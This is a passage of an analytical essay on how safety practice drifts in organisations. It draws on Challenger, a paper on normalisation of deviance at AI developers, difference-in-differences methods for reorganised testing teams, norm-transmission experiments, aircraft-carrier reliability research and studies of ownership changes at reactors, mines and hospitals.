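NASA had better evidence than a count of successes, because it could measure the damaged rings. But people can read a near miss as proof of a safety margin or as a failure. Mulloy told the Commission that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, so the worst damage seen in a joint between segments, 0.053 inches, left a safety factor of about two and a half. The design allowed for no damage, so someone judging by that standard would have seen the same 0.053 inches as a failure.

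On the night before the launch, NASA's managers also left out the flights without ring damage when they looked for an effect of temperature. They saw no pattern among the flights with damage. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, a pattern appeared. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

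### Are AI developers drifting?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) that organisations building advanced AI are prone to the same process. They take four mechanisms from earlier research on organisational failure and from the cases of Challenger, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the 2018 and 2019 crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. They then look for each mechanism at AI developers.

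They argue that production pressure has reversed the burden of proof, so that people who want to delay a model have to show that it is dangerous. False assurance arises when a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm after release. Both the model and the tests then seem sound, which makes it harder to argue for stricter tests next time. Structural secrecy keeps safety teams' findings from influencing the people who decide on releases. Independent oversight is weak because developers write, run and enforce their own evaluations, much as Boeing's employees did a large part of the certification work that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw.

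Barkett and colleagues base their argument on three historical cases and did not measure practice at any laboratory. They acknowledge that "consistency is not proof" and that the same signs would fit organisations learning under difficult conditions. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them exhaustively, which rarely happens without a disaster. Like the Nimrod and Dounreay inquiries, the cases can therefore show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end badly.

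The comparison is weakest on oversight. Barkett and colleagues say Boeing's regulator gradually replaced verification with trust, but they call the governance of AI "embryonic". Oversight that was never strong cannot have eroded, though its weakness may be just as dangerous. Their use of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident has a similar problem. The incident shows that containment failed, but the cause could have been a design mistake rather than a gradual acceptance of lower standards.

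Barkett and colleagues propose comparing successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. If the changes follow new information about safety, the companies are probably learning, and if they follow competitors' moves, normalisation is more likely. This would be worth doing, but it would mostly detect changes that companies made on purpose. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which it justified partly by what rivals might do, would presumably count as evidence of normalisation, even though the company decided on it openly. The comparison would miss a team that had quietly stopped checking half its tests, because the published text would be the same. The paper's other suggestion, comparing former employees' accounts, would reveal more about daily practice but depends on who chooses to speak.

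### Hindsight, loose theories and sensible shortcuts

Anyone who studies an accident knows which warning mattered, but NASA's engineers did not know this beforehand. Vaughan points out that every shuttle mission produced anomalies in many parts, and that NASA stopped flying to fix the ones it thought clearly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct. Waivers were also routine. The Presidential Commission explains that any component that failed the back-up requirement needed one. Among these anomalies and waivers, a waiver for the O-rings would not have stood out.

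Much of the evidence dates from before the Challenger accident. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his management that if the nozzle failure recurred in a joint between segments, the result could be loss of life. In October one of his colleagues began a report with the word "HELP!" The changes in how much damage was considered tolerable are also dated, so a reader in December 1985 could have followed them without the benefit of hindsight. But that reader would not have known whether the O-rings were more dangerous than the other parts flying under waivers. Testing whether this kind of drift predicts failure would require following all of those parts, including the ones that never broke.

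Critics can also object that an explanation based on drift will fit any accident. Reorganisations and gaps between rule and practice are so common that an investigator will usually find one to blame. The helicopter shootdown can also be explained in more than one way. Leveson, Allen and Storey made sense of it with a different model, in which accidents come from inadequate control over safety at each level of an organisation.

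Supporters of Vaughan's theory can also cite the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and managers had come to accept it. NASA had hired more safety staff after Challenger but later cut them, and Vaughan thinks the accumulation of safe flights helped to justify the cuts. However, she worked on the Columbia investigation, and *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she largely wrote the chapter of the investigation's report that compares the two accidents. Columbia is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than a case analysed by someone else would be. A prediction made in advance would be more convincing, for example that exceptions to a rule will multiply during long quiet periods and fall after a near miss. An organisation that logs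 its exceptions could test this.

Rasmussen himself insists that some departures from a rule are sensible. People almost never follow instructions to the letter, and civil servants can stage an effective strike by following them exactly. Even in nuclear power stations, operators' violations often look rational given their workload and the time available. After an accident, investigators can easily find someone who broke a rule by following normal practice, but the same practice may have done no harm on many other days.

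Rasmussen's point about layers of defence partly answers this objection, because a shortcut can make sense to the people who take it and still be unsafe. The testers who reuse yesterday's set-up save forty minutes and have good reason to think nothing has changed. But the network engineers could have changed something overnight, and the testers may never have asked them. If they do ask, and the engineers agree to report every overnight change, the team can openly decide to drop the repeat check, and someone can later find out whether the engineers reported their changes as agreed.

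## How can the two explanations be told apart?

An observer usually arrives after a team like the hypothetical one has moved to another division and its members have started skipping more isolation checks. The observer then has to work out whether they would have done so without the move. The structural explanation and norm drift lead to different predictions about when skipping should rise, in which teams, among which people, and what should stop it.

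### What each explanation predicts

If a move takes away a checker's authority to delay tests on 1 March, the number of skipped safety procedures should jump in March. Drift should produce a slow rise that began before the move and continues at the same pace after it. The difference is less clear in practice, because some structural losses take months to have an effect. Experienced staff resign one at a time, and a map of the network goes out of date gradually. Drift can also happen in sudden jumps. NASA raised its tolerance for damaged O-rings at particular reviews, which followed flights with damage. An observer who finds a sudden jump should therefore check what happened just before it.

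The structural explanation also implies that skipping should rise in teams that moved and stay roughly level in teams that did not. If every team in the company skips more checks, a shared cause is more likely. However, Vaughan's kind of drift happens inside a single working group, so one team can drift while other teams stay strict. Several teams that moved at different times and all began skipping more checks soon afterwards would be much better evidence for the structural explanation than one such team.

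A team's average rate of skipped checks can rise even if nobody who stayed has changed. Suppose six checkers with equal workloads each skip 4 checks in every 100 runs. Three leave during the move, and their replacements each skip 20, so the average rises to 12. That pattern would suggest that the handover failed or that the recruits need training. If instead the three who stayed went from 4 to 12 in the first month, they probably lost authority or time, since they can't have forgotten the procedure. If the rise took two years, drift is more likely, and newcomers would then pick up the looser habit from them.

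How a team responds to a fix can also help tell the two explanations apart. If a checker was skipping checks because nobody would wait for her, restoring her right to stop a test should quickly reduce skipping, but retraining her would achieve little because she already knows what to do. If the team has come to regard the check as a formality, restoring her authority may change nothing because she no longer wants to use it. Companies tend to do everything at once after an incident, which makes it hard to tell which fix worked. A company with several affected teams could restore authority in half of them and retrain the other half, then compare the two halves before giving every team both.

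### A comparison with a team that stayed put

One can put the predictions about timing and scope into a single formula, where y is the number of skipped checks per 100 runs in a given team and month:

y = team effect + period effect + d·moved + g·(time since move)·moved + error

- The team effect is whatever makes one team skip more than another all the time, such as harder tests or a more relaxed manager.
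- The period effect is whatever raises or lowers skipping in all teams in the same month, such as the rush before a release.
- "Moved" equals 1 for the moved team from the date of the move onwards. It equals 0 for that team beforehand, and always for the team that stays put.
- d is the jump at the move, in skipped checks per 100 runs.
- g is the extra skipping that builds up with each month after the move.
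- The error is everything else, including chance. Two checkers might be ill in the same week.

Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences. Suppose that over a year, skipped checks rise from 4 to 12 per 100 runs in the moved team, and from 4 to 7 in a similar team that stays put. If both teams would have followed the same trend without the move, the moved team's rate would also have risen by 3, so the move accounts for the other 5 of its 8 extra skips. In the formula, 12 is the sum of a team effect of 4, a period effect of 3, and 5 for d and g together.

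The 3 might be drift that both teams share, but it might equally come from a deadline or a cut in everyone's budget. Some of the 5 can also be drift, if the move triggered it. It would therefore be a mistake to label the 5 "structure" and the 3 "drift".

The calculation depends on the assumption about trends, which nobody can check directly because nobody can observe what would have happened to the treated group without the treatment (*Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences*, 2019). Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, add that the move must have no effect before it happens and must not affect the comparison team. Suppose the checkers heard about the move early and were already skipping 4 checks instead of their usual 3. Without the move they would have ended the year at 6, so the true effect is 6 rather than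 the calculated 5. The same error would arise if the unmoved team had lent a checker to the moved one and therefore skipped an extra check in every 100 runs.

The estimated effect can also depend on whether changes are measured on an absolute or a proportional scale. Both teams here start at 4 skips, so the moved team's expected total is 7 whether one adds 3, the other team's increase, or multiplies by 1.75. If the moved team had instead gone from 8 to 16, adding 3 would give an expected 11 and an effect of 5, while multiplying by 1.75 would give an expected 14 and an effect of 2. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) notes that trends which are parallel on one scale are usually not parallel on another. The easiest remedy is to choose a comparison team that started at about the same level.

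If each of the four rates came from only 100 runs, the estimate of 5 could easily be due to chance, because its standard error would be about 5. With 400 runs behind each rate, the standard error falls to about 2.5, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 10. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats every run as independent. Roth and colleagues warn that something which affects a whole group, such as a long illness in a small team, doesn't average out however many observations come from that group. With one moved team and one unmoved team, a company can't distinguish such an event from an effect of the move. A company that has moved ten teams is much better placed to do so.

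### Telling a jump from a slope

Two readings a year apart cannot separate d from g. The table gives three ways for the moved team to go from 4 to 12 skipped checks per 100 runs while the unmoved team goes from 4 to 7.

| Months after the move | Unmoved team | Jump only (d = 5) | Slope only (g = 5/12) | Both (d = 2, g = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 9.75 | 6 | 7.5 |
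| 6 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 8 | 9 |
| 9 | 6.25 | 11.25 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 7 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

An observer could distinguish these paths fairly easily after three months if the counts were large enough, but not by looking only after a year. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* gives two measurements before the change and two after it as the minimum for estimating a change of slope. In practice one would want many more, because any two points lie on a straight line.

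Researchers already use this method to study rule changes in other fields. *Impact of legislative reform on coercive measure use* compares child and adolescent psychiatry in Stockholm with services for young adults in the same region and with child psychiatry in Finland. Its formula has one term for the immediate difference from the comparison groups and another for the difference in slope, which correspond to d and g. It also adjusts for the number of patients or patient-days, much as a rate per 100 runs adjusts for the number of tests a team carries out.

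Several readings from before the move also help show whether the two teams had been following similar trends, although similar trends before the move might not have continued without it. Roth and colleagues borrow an example from Kahn-Lang and Lang: boys and girls grow at similar rates until about 13 and then diverge, so a comparison of their heights could wrongly suggest that bar mitzvahs make boys taller. Small differences in trend are also easy to miss. In a simple case that Roth and colleagues work through, a steady divergence that the usual test detects only half the time also produces a false effect half the time, rather than the expected one time in twenty. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020) cautions that trends close to a floor may not be informative, which is a problem for teams that skip almost no checks, because a team that skips none cannot improve.

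Roth and colleagues recommend asking how wrong the assumption would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose the gap between the two teams never changed by more than 2 skips per 100 runs in any year before the move. Leaving chance aside, a change unrelated to the move would have to be at least two and a half times as large as any of those earlier changes to explain all 5 extra skips. Someone who knows the company can then judge whether anything else that year could have had so large an effect.

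### What defeats the comparison

Commercial pressure is the most obvious rival cause. A company in a hurry to release a model may move its testers closer to the product team, and the same hurry may lead the testers to skip checks. If the pressure falls equally on both teams, the period effect accounts for it. But executives are likely to move the team whose work is holding up the release, so the team that moves will often be under the most pressure. Similarly, before the Nimrod crash, the need for savings drove most of the reorganisation and also led to staff cuts.

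With a second comparison team, we can estimate a range for the move's effect even if no unmoved team was under exactly the same pressure as the moved one. Suppose another unmoved team, under even more pressure than the moved one, went from 4 skips to 10. If the moved team's pressure was between the other two teams', its skips would have risen by between 3 and 6 without the move. They rose by 8, so the move accounts for between 2 and 5 of the extra skips.

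Executives also move teams because the teams are failing. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, prove that the assumption about trends holds only if the trend a group would have followed anyway is unrelated, on average, to whatever determined which groups got the change. Moving a team because its building is closing probably meets that condition. Moving it because of last quarter's results probably doesn't, and this can make the move look either better or worse than it was. Suppose a team that normally skips 4 checks a quarter skips 9, and executives move it in response. If it then returns to 4 by itself while its neighbour stays level, the move will seem to have prevented 5 skips. But if the team was in lasting decline, the move will seem to have caused a decline that had begun before it.

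Ghanem and colleagues also tested the method on a job-training programme whose effect had been measured in a randomised experiment. Without adjustment, the difference-in-differences estimate had a large bias. The trainees and the comparison group had been very different before the training, which made the method sensitive to small failures of its assumptions. Adjusting for background characteristics reduced the bias. This is a reason to distrust comparisons between very different safety teams, such as a small team of specialists and a large team that runs routine tests.

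Changes in reporting can even reverse the result. Suppose both teams used to record only half of their skipped checks, so the true starting rate was 8 in each. The moved team's new division records every skip automatically, so its 12 is accurate. The unmoved team still records half, so its true figure is 14, not 7. Skipping has then risen by 4 in the moved team and by 6 in the other, so the move appears to have prevented 2 skips instead of causing 5. To guard against this, one person should apply the same definition of a skipped check to a sample of the original test logs from both teams, from before and after the move.

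Finally, both explanations may be true because the move started the drift. The checker's new manager doesn't know that the checker is allowed to delay a test, so under deadline the checker lets two go ahead unchecked, and nothing happens. After a few months the testers no longer expect to wait for her, and the people who join that autumn never learn that testers used to wait. The last column of the table shows this case, with a jump of 2 and a slope that adds 3 more over the year. None of the 5 would have happened without the move, but restoring the checker's authority may undo only the jump of 2. A manager who sees skipping fall from 12 to 10 could easily conclude that the move was a minor cause, when most of its effect had become a habit.

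Drift can also come first and make a later move more harmful. Suppose the network engineers stopped sending the checker formal notices of changes years ago because she heard about them over lunch. If she is then moved away, she no longer learns how the network has changed. The missing notices or the move alone would have done little harm, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the damage each one caused.

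### Experiments on passing on a norm

In a laboratory, researchers can choose at random which groups to disturb, which removes most of these difficulties. Jacobs and Campbell took this approach in 1961 to study whether a norm survives as a group's members are replaced. They used an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. People have to guess how far it moves, so they are easily influenced by one another. Those who had not been influenced guessed about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell planted confederates who claimed to see 15 or 16 inches. After each round of judgments, they replaced one member with a newcomer, until no confederates remained.

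MacNeil and Sherif (1976) recount in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* that the inflated norm decayed sharply towards the natural one in all four experimental conditions, which used groups of two to four people and one to three confederates. The number of confederates made little clear difference. Jacobs and Campbell attributed the decay to each newcomer giving estimates slightly closer to the natural norm than the people who had taught him.

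MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the norm had collapsed so quickly because it was both far from the natural one and allowed almost no variation. They repeated the experiment with groups of four teenage boys and two much broader norms, one of 9 to 15 inches and one of 15 to 21. Other groups, left to themselves, settled on 2 to 8 inches. In the first round without confederates, 93% of the newcomers' estimates fell within the milder norm, compared with 55% for the more extreme one. The figures were 70% and 5% by the fourth round, and 25% and zero by the eighth. MacNeil and Sherif had only two groups in each condition, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between the two norms is large.

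These experiments show that a norm can shift gradually without any change in authority, workload or rewards. But they do not fully separate drift from the effects of structure, because the researchers were replacing the staff. A team that loses one experienced member every few months after a move could show the same gradual change. That is another reason to follow individual checkers over time instead of relying on the shape of the curve.

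Weick and Gilfillan's 1971 experiment, which MacNeil and Sherif also describe, used a task closer to a working procedure. Three people who could not communicate each chose a number from 0 to 10, and the numbers had to add up to a target. The researchers gave some groups an easy method for choosing and others a complicated one, then replaced members one at a time for 11 generations. By the fourth generation, the groups with the complicated method had changed to an easier one. Those with an easy method kept it to the end, even though other methods would have been just as easy. If safety teams behave the same way, turnover should weaken the forty-minute check long before it affects a two-minute one.

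New norms can also emerge as people pass information on, as *Norms emerge through iterated learning* found. Participants read short texts about imaginary creatures, including a warning that purple berries are poisonous to one kind, and passed the message through four generations of 90 people each. Turnover therefore need not always weaken a group's rules.

### An experiment on merging two groups

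Jacobs and Campbell replaced people one at a time, whereas Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, changed the structure in a single step. They gave pairs of students the same 16 photographs of offices. One student, the manager, described eight of them so that the other, the employee, could pick them out in the right order. Pairs earned more for finishing faster. Over 20 rounds, each pair developed a private shorthand. One pair first described a photograph at length as three people looking at charts on two computers, and eventually just called it "PowerPoint". The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the last.

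In each of 11 sessions, Weber and Camerer then merged two pairs into one firm, with a manager from one pair directing both her old partner and an employee from the other. The average time jumped from 48 seconds to 130. It then fell with practice, averaging 61 seconds over the last five of the ten rounds, but this was still slower than the pairs' average of 52 seconds just before the merger. Performance was worse after the merger in every session. In five control sessions, groups of three worked together from the start and were as fast as the pairs, so the extra member alone does not explain why the merged groups were slower.

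The old partners slowed down too. In the first round after the merger, they took 114 seconds on average and the newcomers took 146. By the fourth round, both took about 80. While a manager explained a picture to one employee, the other had to wait. So both newcomers and long-standing staff can get worse immediately after a merger without either having become careless.

Participants underestimated the disruption, guessing beforehand that the average time after the merger would be 69 seconds, when it was actually 86. Afterwards they tended to blame their colleagues. Employees who had joined from the other pair rated their old manager's competence at 6.7 out of 9 and their new manager's at 4.8. The acquiring pair recognised that the newcomer had a harder job, but on average still rated him as less competent than they rated each other. An investigator who interviews staff after a real merger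 should therefore expect them to overstate how much of the disruption came from incompetent colleagues rather than from the merger.

In the formula, this is a positive d followed by a negative g. A company that measured its safety checks only in the month after a reorganisation could mistake temporary confusion for lasting damage.

### How closely do these tasks resemble safety work?

The light experiments least resemble a reorganised safety team. The light never moved, so groups that abandoned the planted norm were getting closer to the truth, whereas a safety team that abandons a sound check is making a mistake. People abandon checks mainly because of effort and deadlines, which Weick and Gilfillan's game captures better. The boys in the light experiments also had no written rule to look up and nothing to lose by changing their minds. MacNeil and Sherif accept that people keep norms much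 longer in matters they care about, such as religion and politics, and many safety staff care a great deal about their work.

Like a merged safety team, Weber and Camerer's students had a shared task and needed to understand each other. Weber and Camerer regard the students' shorthand as a deliberately minimal version of culture, and expect more trouble in real organisations, which have more to disagree about. But real teams can prepare. Some of the students asked for a few minutes to talk before the merged rounds began, and a company can give its staff several weeks.

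The students could also see exactly how slow they were after every round, and being slow cost them money. A team that skips an isolation check usually sees nothing go wrong, so it has much less reason to recover. The students also could not skip the task, whereas checkers who suddenly need twice as long for each check may start to leave some out. The experiment measured speed, so it cannot show whether they would.

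A closer test would give each group a tedious check that costs it money every round and prevents a loss so rare that most groups never experience it. The researchers could then merge some groups at random, replace members one by one in others, and leave the rest alone. They could count the checks each person skipped in every round to see whether a merger causes a sudden rise in skipping, whether turnover causes a gradual one, and whether the merged groups ever go back to following the rule.

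## Do hazardous organisations become less safe when they are reorganised or change hands?

The volunteers in these experiments handled nothing dangerous. A US Navy aircraft carrier replaces nearly all of its crew every forty months, much as MacNeil and Sherif replaced the teenage boys in their experiment, but the crew land jets on a short, moving runway among fuel and live bombs. If replacing people always weakened strict norms, carriers should be among the first places where it happened.

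### How carriers stay strict with new crews

In 1984 Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did hazardous work every day and had few accidents. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, they looked at aircraft carriers, nuclear power stations, electricity networks and air traffic control. Their reports introduced the idea of the high-reliability organisation (HRO), which has far fewer serious accidents than would be expected for such difficult work.

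For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed two aircraft carriers under four captains. They found that the manuals described single tasks in detail but rarely explained how the tasks fitted together, and that no two ships worked in quite the same way. Half of the officers left each year. The squadrons that fly the aircraft also leave periodically and rejoin later, so a carrier regularly loses the unit that does its central work and has to reintegrate it.

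Much of the continuity comes from the chief petty officers, long-serving specialists who move among similar ships. Many officers have also served on other carriers. A newcomer in the laboratory could learn the planted norm only from the few people in the room, whereas a new sailor arrives with the Navy's basic training and joins people who have done the work elsewhere. Sailors also rotate at different times, so there are always experienced sailors aboard to teach the new ones. Everyone except the most junior is training somebody else while learning a job.

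The ship's checks also overlap. When a jet lands, a hook on its tail catches a cable stretched across the deck, and separate teams set four engines to absorb the force for that aircraft's weight and speed. The crew call out the settings and repeat them in two other places, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. Experienced listeners barely follow the words, but they react at once to anything that doesn't fit. Most of them have other jobs, so the checking requires few extra people.

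Although the Navy is otherwise a steep hierarchy, even the lowest-ranking sailor on a flight deck has a duty to halt flying if something looks wrong, without asking a superior first. Officers may criticise the decision later, but they don't penalise a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one for being right. This stop authority survives turnover because it belongs to everyone on deck and doesn't depend on a manager remembering that they granted it to a particular person.

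Rochlin and colleagues even think that crew turnover protects a carrier from complacency. Young officers question old habits and the chiefs defend them, which keeps both groups attentive to the details. If so, turnover would counteract norm drift, but the researchers had no carrier with a stable crew for comparison.

Turnover is safe only if the crew have time to learn. Before each deployment a carrier goes through a workup, many weeks of practice that start with single aircraft and build up to crowded decks. Rochlin and colleagues followed one ship whose workup was cut by two weeks to save money. It had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers thought the danger to people and equipment was visibly higher. The crew coped, but they were unhappy with their performance and morale suffered. The researchers also warn that the Navy is a "can-do" organisation, reluctant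 to admit it isn't ready until it is well into danger.

The management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed research on HROs into five principles, in their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2001):

- Preoccupation with failure means treating a small fault as a possible sign of a larger one.
- Reluctance to simplify means resisting the first convenient explanation of a fault.
- Sensitivity to operations means that managers know how people are doing the work today, as well as how the plan says they should.
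- Commitment to resilience means practising how to contain and recover from errors that get through.
- Deference to expertise means letting the person who knows most about a problem decide, whatever that person's rank.

A reorganisation could damage any of these. For instance, the invented team's new manager may know little about daily operations and not know whose expertise to defer to.

### The trouble with studying successes

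The Berkeley team chose organisations that already had good records. A badly run carrier with the same overlapping checks and constant training would not have been in the sample, so the studies cannot show that these habits caused the good records. The Nimrod and Dounreay inquiries have the opposite problem, because they looked at organisations where something had already gone wrong and found that they had been reorganised.

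The records are also hard to interpret. During the fieldwork, the carrier Enterprise logged its 250,000th arrested landing, which meant about a million engine settings, with no recorded case of a wrong setting destroying an aircraft. Rochlin and colleagues put the fleet-wide rate of uncorrected errors with serious consequences at about one per million settings. At that rate, an average ship would have a 37% chance of getting through a million settings without one. Nobody documented the errors that crews corrected in time, though these would be much better evidence of how well people were setting the engines.

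The long-term improvement has several possible causes. Flight Safety Australia quotes US Navy figures of 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. These are counts, so they depend on how much the Navy flew. The Navy also introduced angled flight decks and better landing aids over that period.

*Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original researchers studied parts of organisations, such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole. It also retells a story about an army gun drill in which nobody could explain one soldier's part, until a veteran of the First World War recognised that the job had been to hold the horses. Some of the strictness in an HRO may likewise have outlived its purpose, and losing it would do no harm.

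In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the optimistic view on the organisations that controlled American nuclear weapons. They had redundancy, discipline and intensive training, and had never accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon, but Sagan found a series of near-accidents. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he mistook for an intruder, and raised the sabotage alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and gave the signal to take off, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove on to the runway to stop them.

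The alarm was a safety measure, but it had created a new way for the system to fail. Sagan thought his evidence fitted the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" better. Perrow held that some systems will occasionally fail however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and leave no time to recover. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) are dissatisfied with both schools. They distinguish reliability from safety because every part of a system can do exactly what its designers intended and the whole can still cause an accident.

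The carrier studies still show, more narrowly, that a strict procedure can survive near-total turnover and repeated regrouping, so loosening is not inevitable. They also suggest that this requires long workups, constant teaching and a supply of experienced people who stay in the system.

### Two organisations that lost strictness

In 1996 NASA handed much of the daily operation of the space shuttle to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. NASA's own staff inspected less of the work directly and relied more on reviewing information about it. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia in 2003 examined this shift alongside years of cuts to NASA's workforce. It found that the shuttle's safety staff depended for their funding on the programme they were supposed to check, and that they said little when managers discussed the foam that had struck the wing. The board recommended a separate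 engineering authority, funded by NASA headquarters, to control the technical requirements and all waivers of them.

The contract cannot have started the tolerance of foam damage, because foam had been coming off since the first shuttle flights in 1981. But it may have made that tolerance harder to reverse, since fewer people at NASA were in a position to challenge it. Columbia therefore looks like a case in which safety practice had already loosened before the contract, and the organisation that followed failed to correct it.

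The US Navy's surface fleet became less strict without any comparable handover. In June and August 2017, two destroyers, the Fitzgerald and the John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships in Asian waters, killing 17 sailors. Crews must regularly prove their competence in each kind of task to stay certified for it. In September 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 37% of the warfare certifications held by cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June. More than two-thirds of those had lapsed at least five months earlier. The expired share had grown more than fivefold since the office's May 2015 report.

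These crews served in the same navy as the carrier crews, with the same ranks and the same regular rotation of people. But ships based in Japan were in such demand that their schedules included no dedicated training periods. In effect, the Navy permanently took away training time, as it had done to Rochlin's carrier for two weeks. The percentage of expired certificates directly measures whether people were following a safety procedure, and the auditors could see it getting worse before anyone died. An expired certificate doesn't prove that a crew was incompetent, though, and the percentage alone doesn't explain either collision.

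### Selling nuclear plants and railways

Researchers wrote about all these cases because of an accident or a reputation. Studies of ownership can include every plant or hospital that changed hands, whatever happened afterwards, and most use the difference-in-differences comparison. However, a sale changes who sets the budget and who keeps the profit, while the safety team may keep its manager and tasks. These studies therefore provide better evidence about new incentives than about new reporting lines.

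In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The buyers sold electricity on a competitive market rather than at regulated prices, as the utilities had, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would skimp on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the sold reactors with those that stayed with utilities, adjusting for differences in technology and size.

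Safety seemed to improve at the sold plants. Hausman reports fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, lower radiation exposure among staff and fewer of the unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction. The estimates are noisy because all of these are rare, but they held up under several versions of the analysis. The plants were also running more, which might have been expected to bring more incidents. Hausman cites Davis and Wolfram's earlier finding that generation at sold plants rose by 10 percentage points, and Karney, in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019), confirmed with extra years of data that output rose.

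Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they regarded as problems in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller and less significant. When they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only the years before 2008, it was no longer significant. Hausman responded in a *Comment* (2019) in the same journal. An effect that depends so heavily on two years is weak evidence that the sales made reactors safer. Critics had predicted that the sales would make reactors more dangerous, but neither Hausman nor Lei and Tsai found that they did.

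Britain's railway had a more drastic reorganisation. Between 1994 and 1997 the government broke up and sold the national operator, which separated the company that owned the track from the companies that ran the trains and the contractors who maintained the line. In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (2007), Andrew Evans extended the trend in train accidents from before privatisation and compared the later record with it, since there was no unsold British railway to use as a comparison. He found no evidence that accidents had become more common than the earlier trend implied.

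This approach is weaker than Hausman's, because other changes after 1994 could have hidden a harmful effect. Serious crashes are also so rare that a handful can change the results. And the national average can be good even when there is the kind of gap between units that the Nimrod inquiry found. In October 2000 a train derailed at Hatfield, north of London, killing four people. The rail that broke was already known to be cracked, but the track owner and its contractors had not replaced it.

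### Buyouts in factories and mines

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that safety improved at American companies that left the stock market through private-equity buyouts between 1997 and 2007. Private-equity firms buy companies with investors' money and large loans, usually hoping to sell them at a profit within a few years, so one might expect them to spend less on safety.

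The study compared each workplace that went through a buyout with up to five others of similar size in the same industry that never had, from four years before the deal to four years after it. The main analysis covered workplaces with at least 100 employees. Before the buyouts, there were about 6.7 injuries a year for every 100 employees. Relative to the comparison group, that rate fell by between 0.74 and 1.00, or 11% to 15%, across three versions of the estimate, all significant at the 5% level or better. More serious injuries, those that forced people to miss work or change their duties, fell by 7% to 13%. Injury rates changed little in the first year and fell in the second, as one would expect if managers needed time to alter the work.

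Recorded injuries could also fall because people stop reporting them. Cohn and colleagues therefore looked at government inspections made without advance notice. The chance that inspectors found a serious violation fell by 22% to 29%, and the chance that they found any violation fell by 9% to 12%. Because the inspectors don't work for the company, these figures are better evidence than the injury logs that practice improved.

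A change of owner alone does not seem to have been enough. An earlier draft, *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2018), reported no such decline when private-equity firms bought companies that were already private. Leaving the stock market may be what helped, because managers no longer had to worry about the next quarter's results. The researchers found some support for this but call their conclusions speculative. The executives they interviewed described closer monitoring at every level and a return to the company's core business.

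Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety deteriorated when American coal mines passed from private owners to companies listed on the stock market, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. The decline was concentrated in mines whose previous owners had stronger local ties. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rise with a company's debt and when its cash flow suddenly drops. Buyouts usually add debt, and injuries fell less after buyouts that involved more of it, though that estimate is imprecise.

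### Hospitals under new owners

Private-equity buyers had a different effect on hospitals. In *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity*, Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) compared 51 American hospitals bought by private-equity firms with 259 similar ones that were not. The data covered about 4.8 million hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. They counted generally preventable harms that patients acquired in hospital, such as falls, infections and severe pressure sores.

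These harms rose by 4.6 per 10,000 stays relative to the comparison hospitals (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.2), a 25% increase from the level before the purchase. Falls increased by 27%. Bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that carry drugs into a large vein, rose by 38%, although the hospitals inserted 16% fewer lines. If both figures are accurate, infections per line rose by more than 60%.

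The central-line result comes closest to measuring a safety procedure. Staff prevent these infections largely by following a fixed routine of washing, covering and disinfecting every time, and a nurse in a hurry can skip a step with no visible effect that day. But Kannan and colleagues counted infections rather than skipped steps, so they cannot tell whether staff followed the routine less often or less well, or left the lines in for longer.

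Surgical infections appeared to double, from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000, but the adjusted estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. Deaths in hospital fell slightly. However, the bought hospitals were admitting slightly younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere, and by 30 days after discharge mortality did not differ. Anyone looking only at deaths in hospital could have concluded that care had improved.

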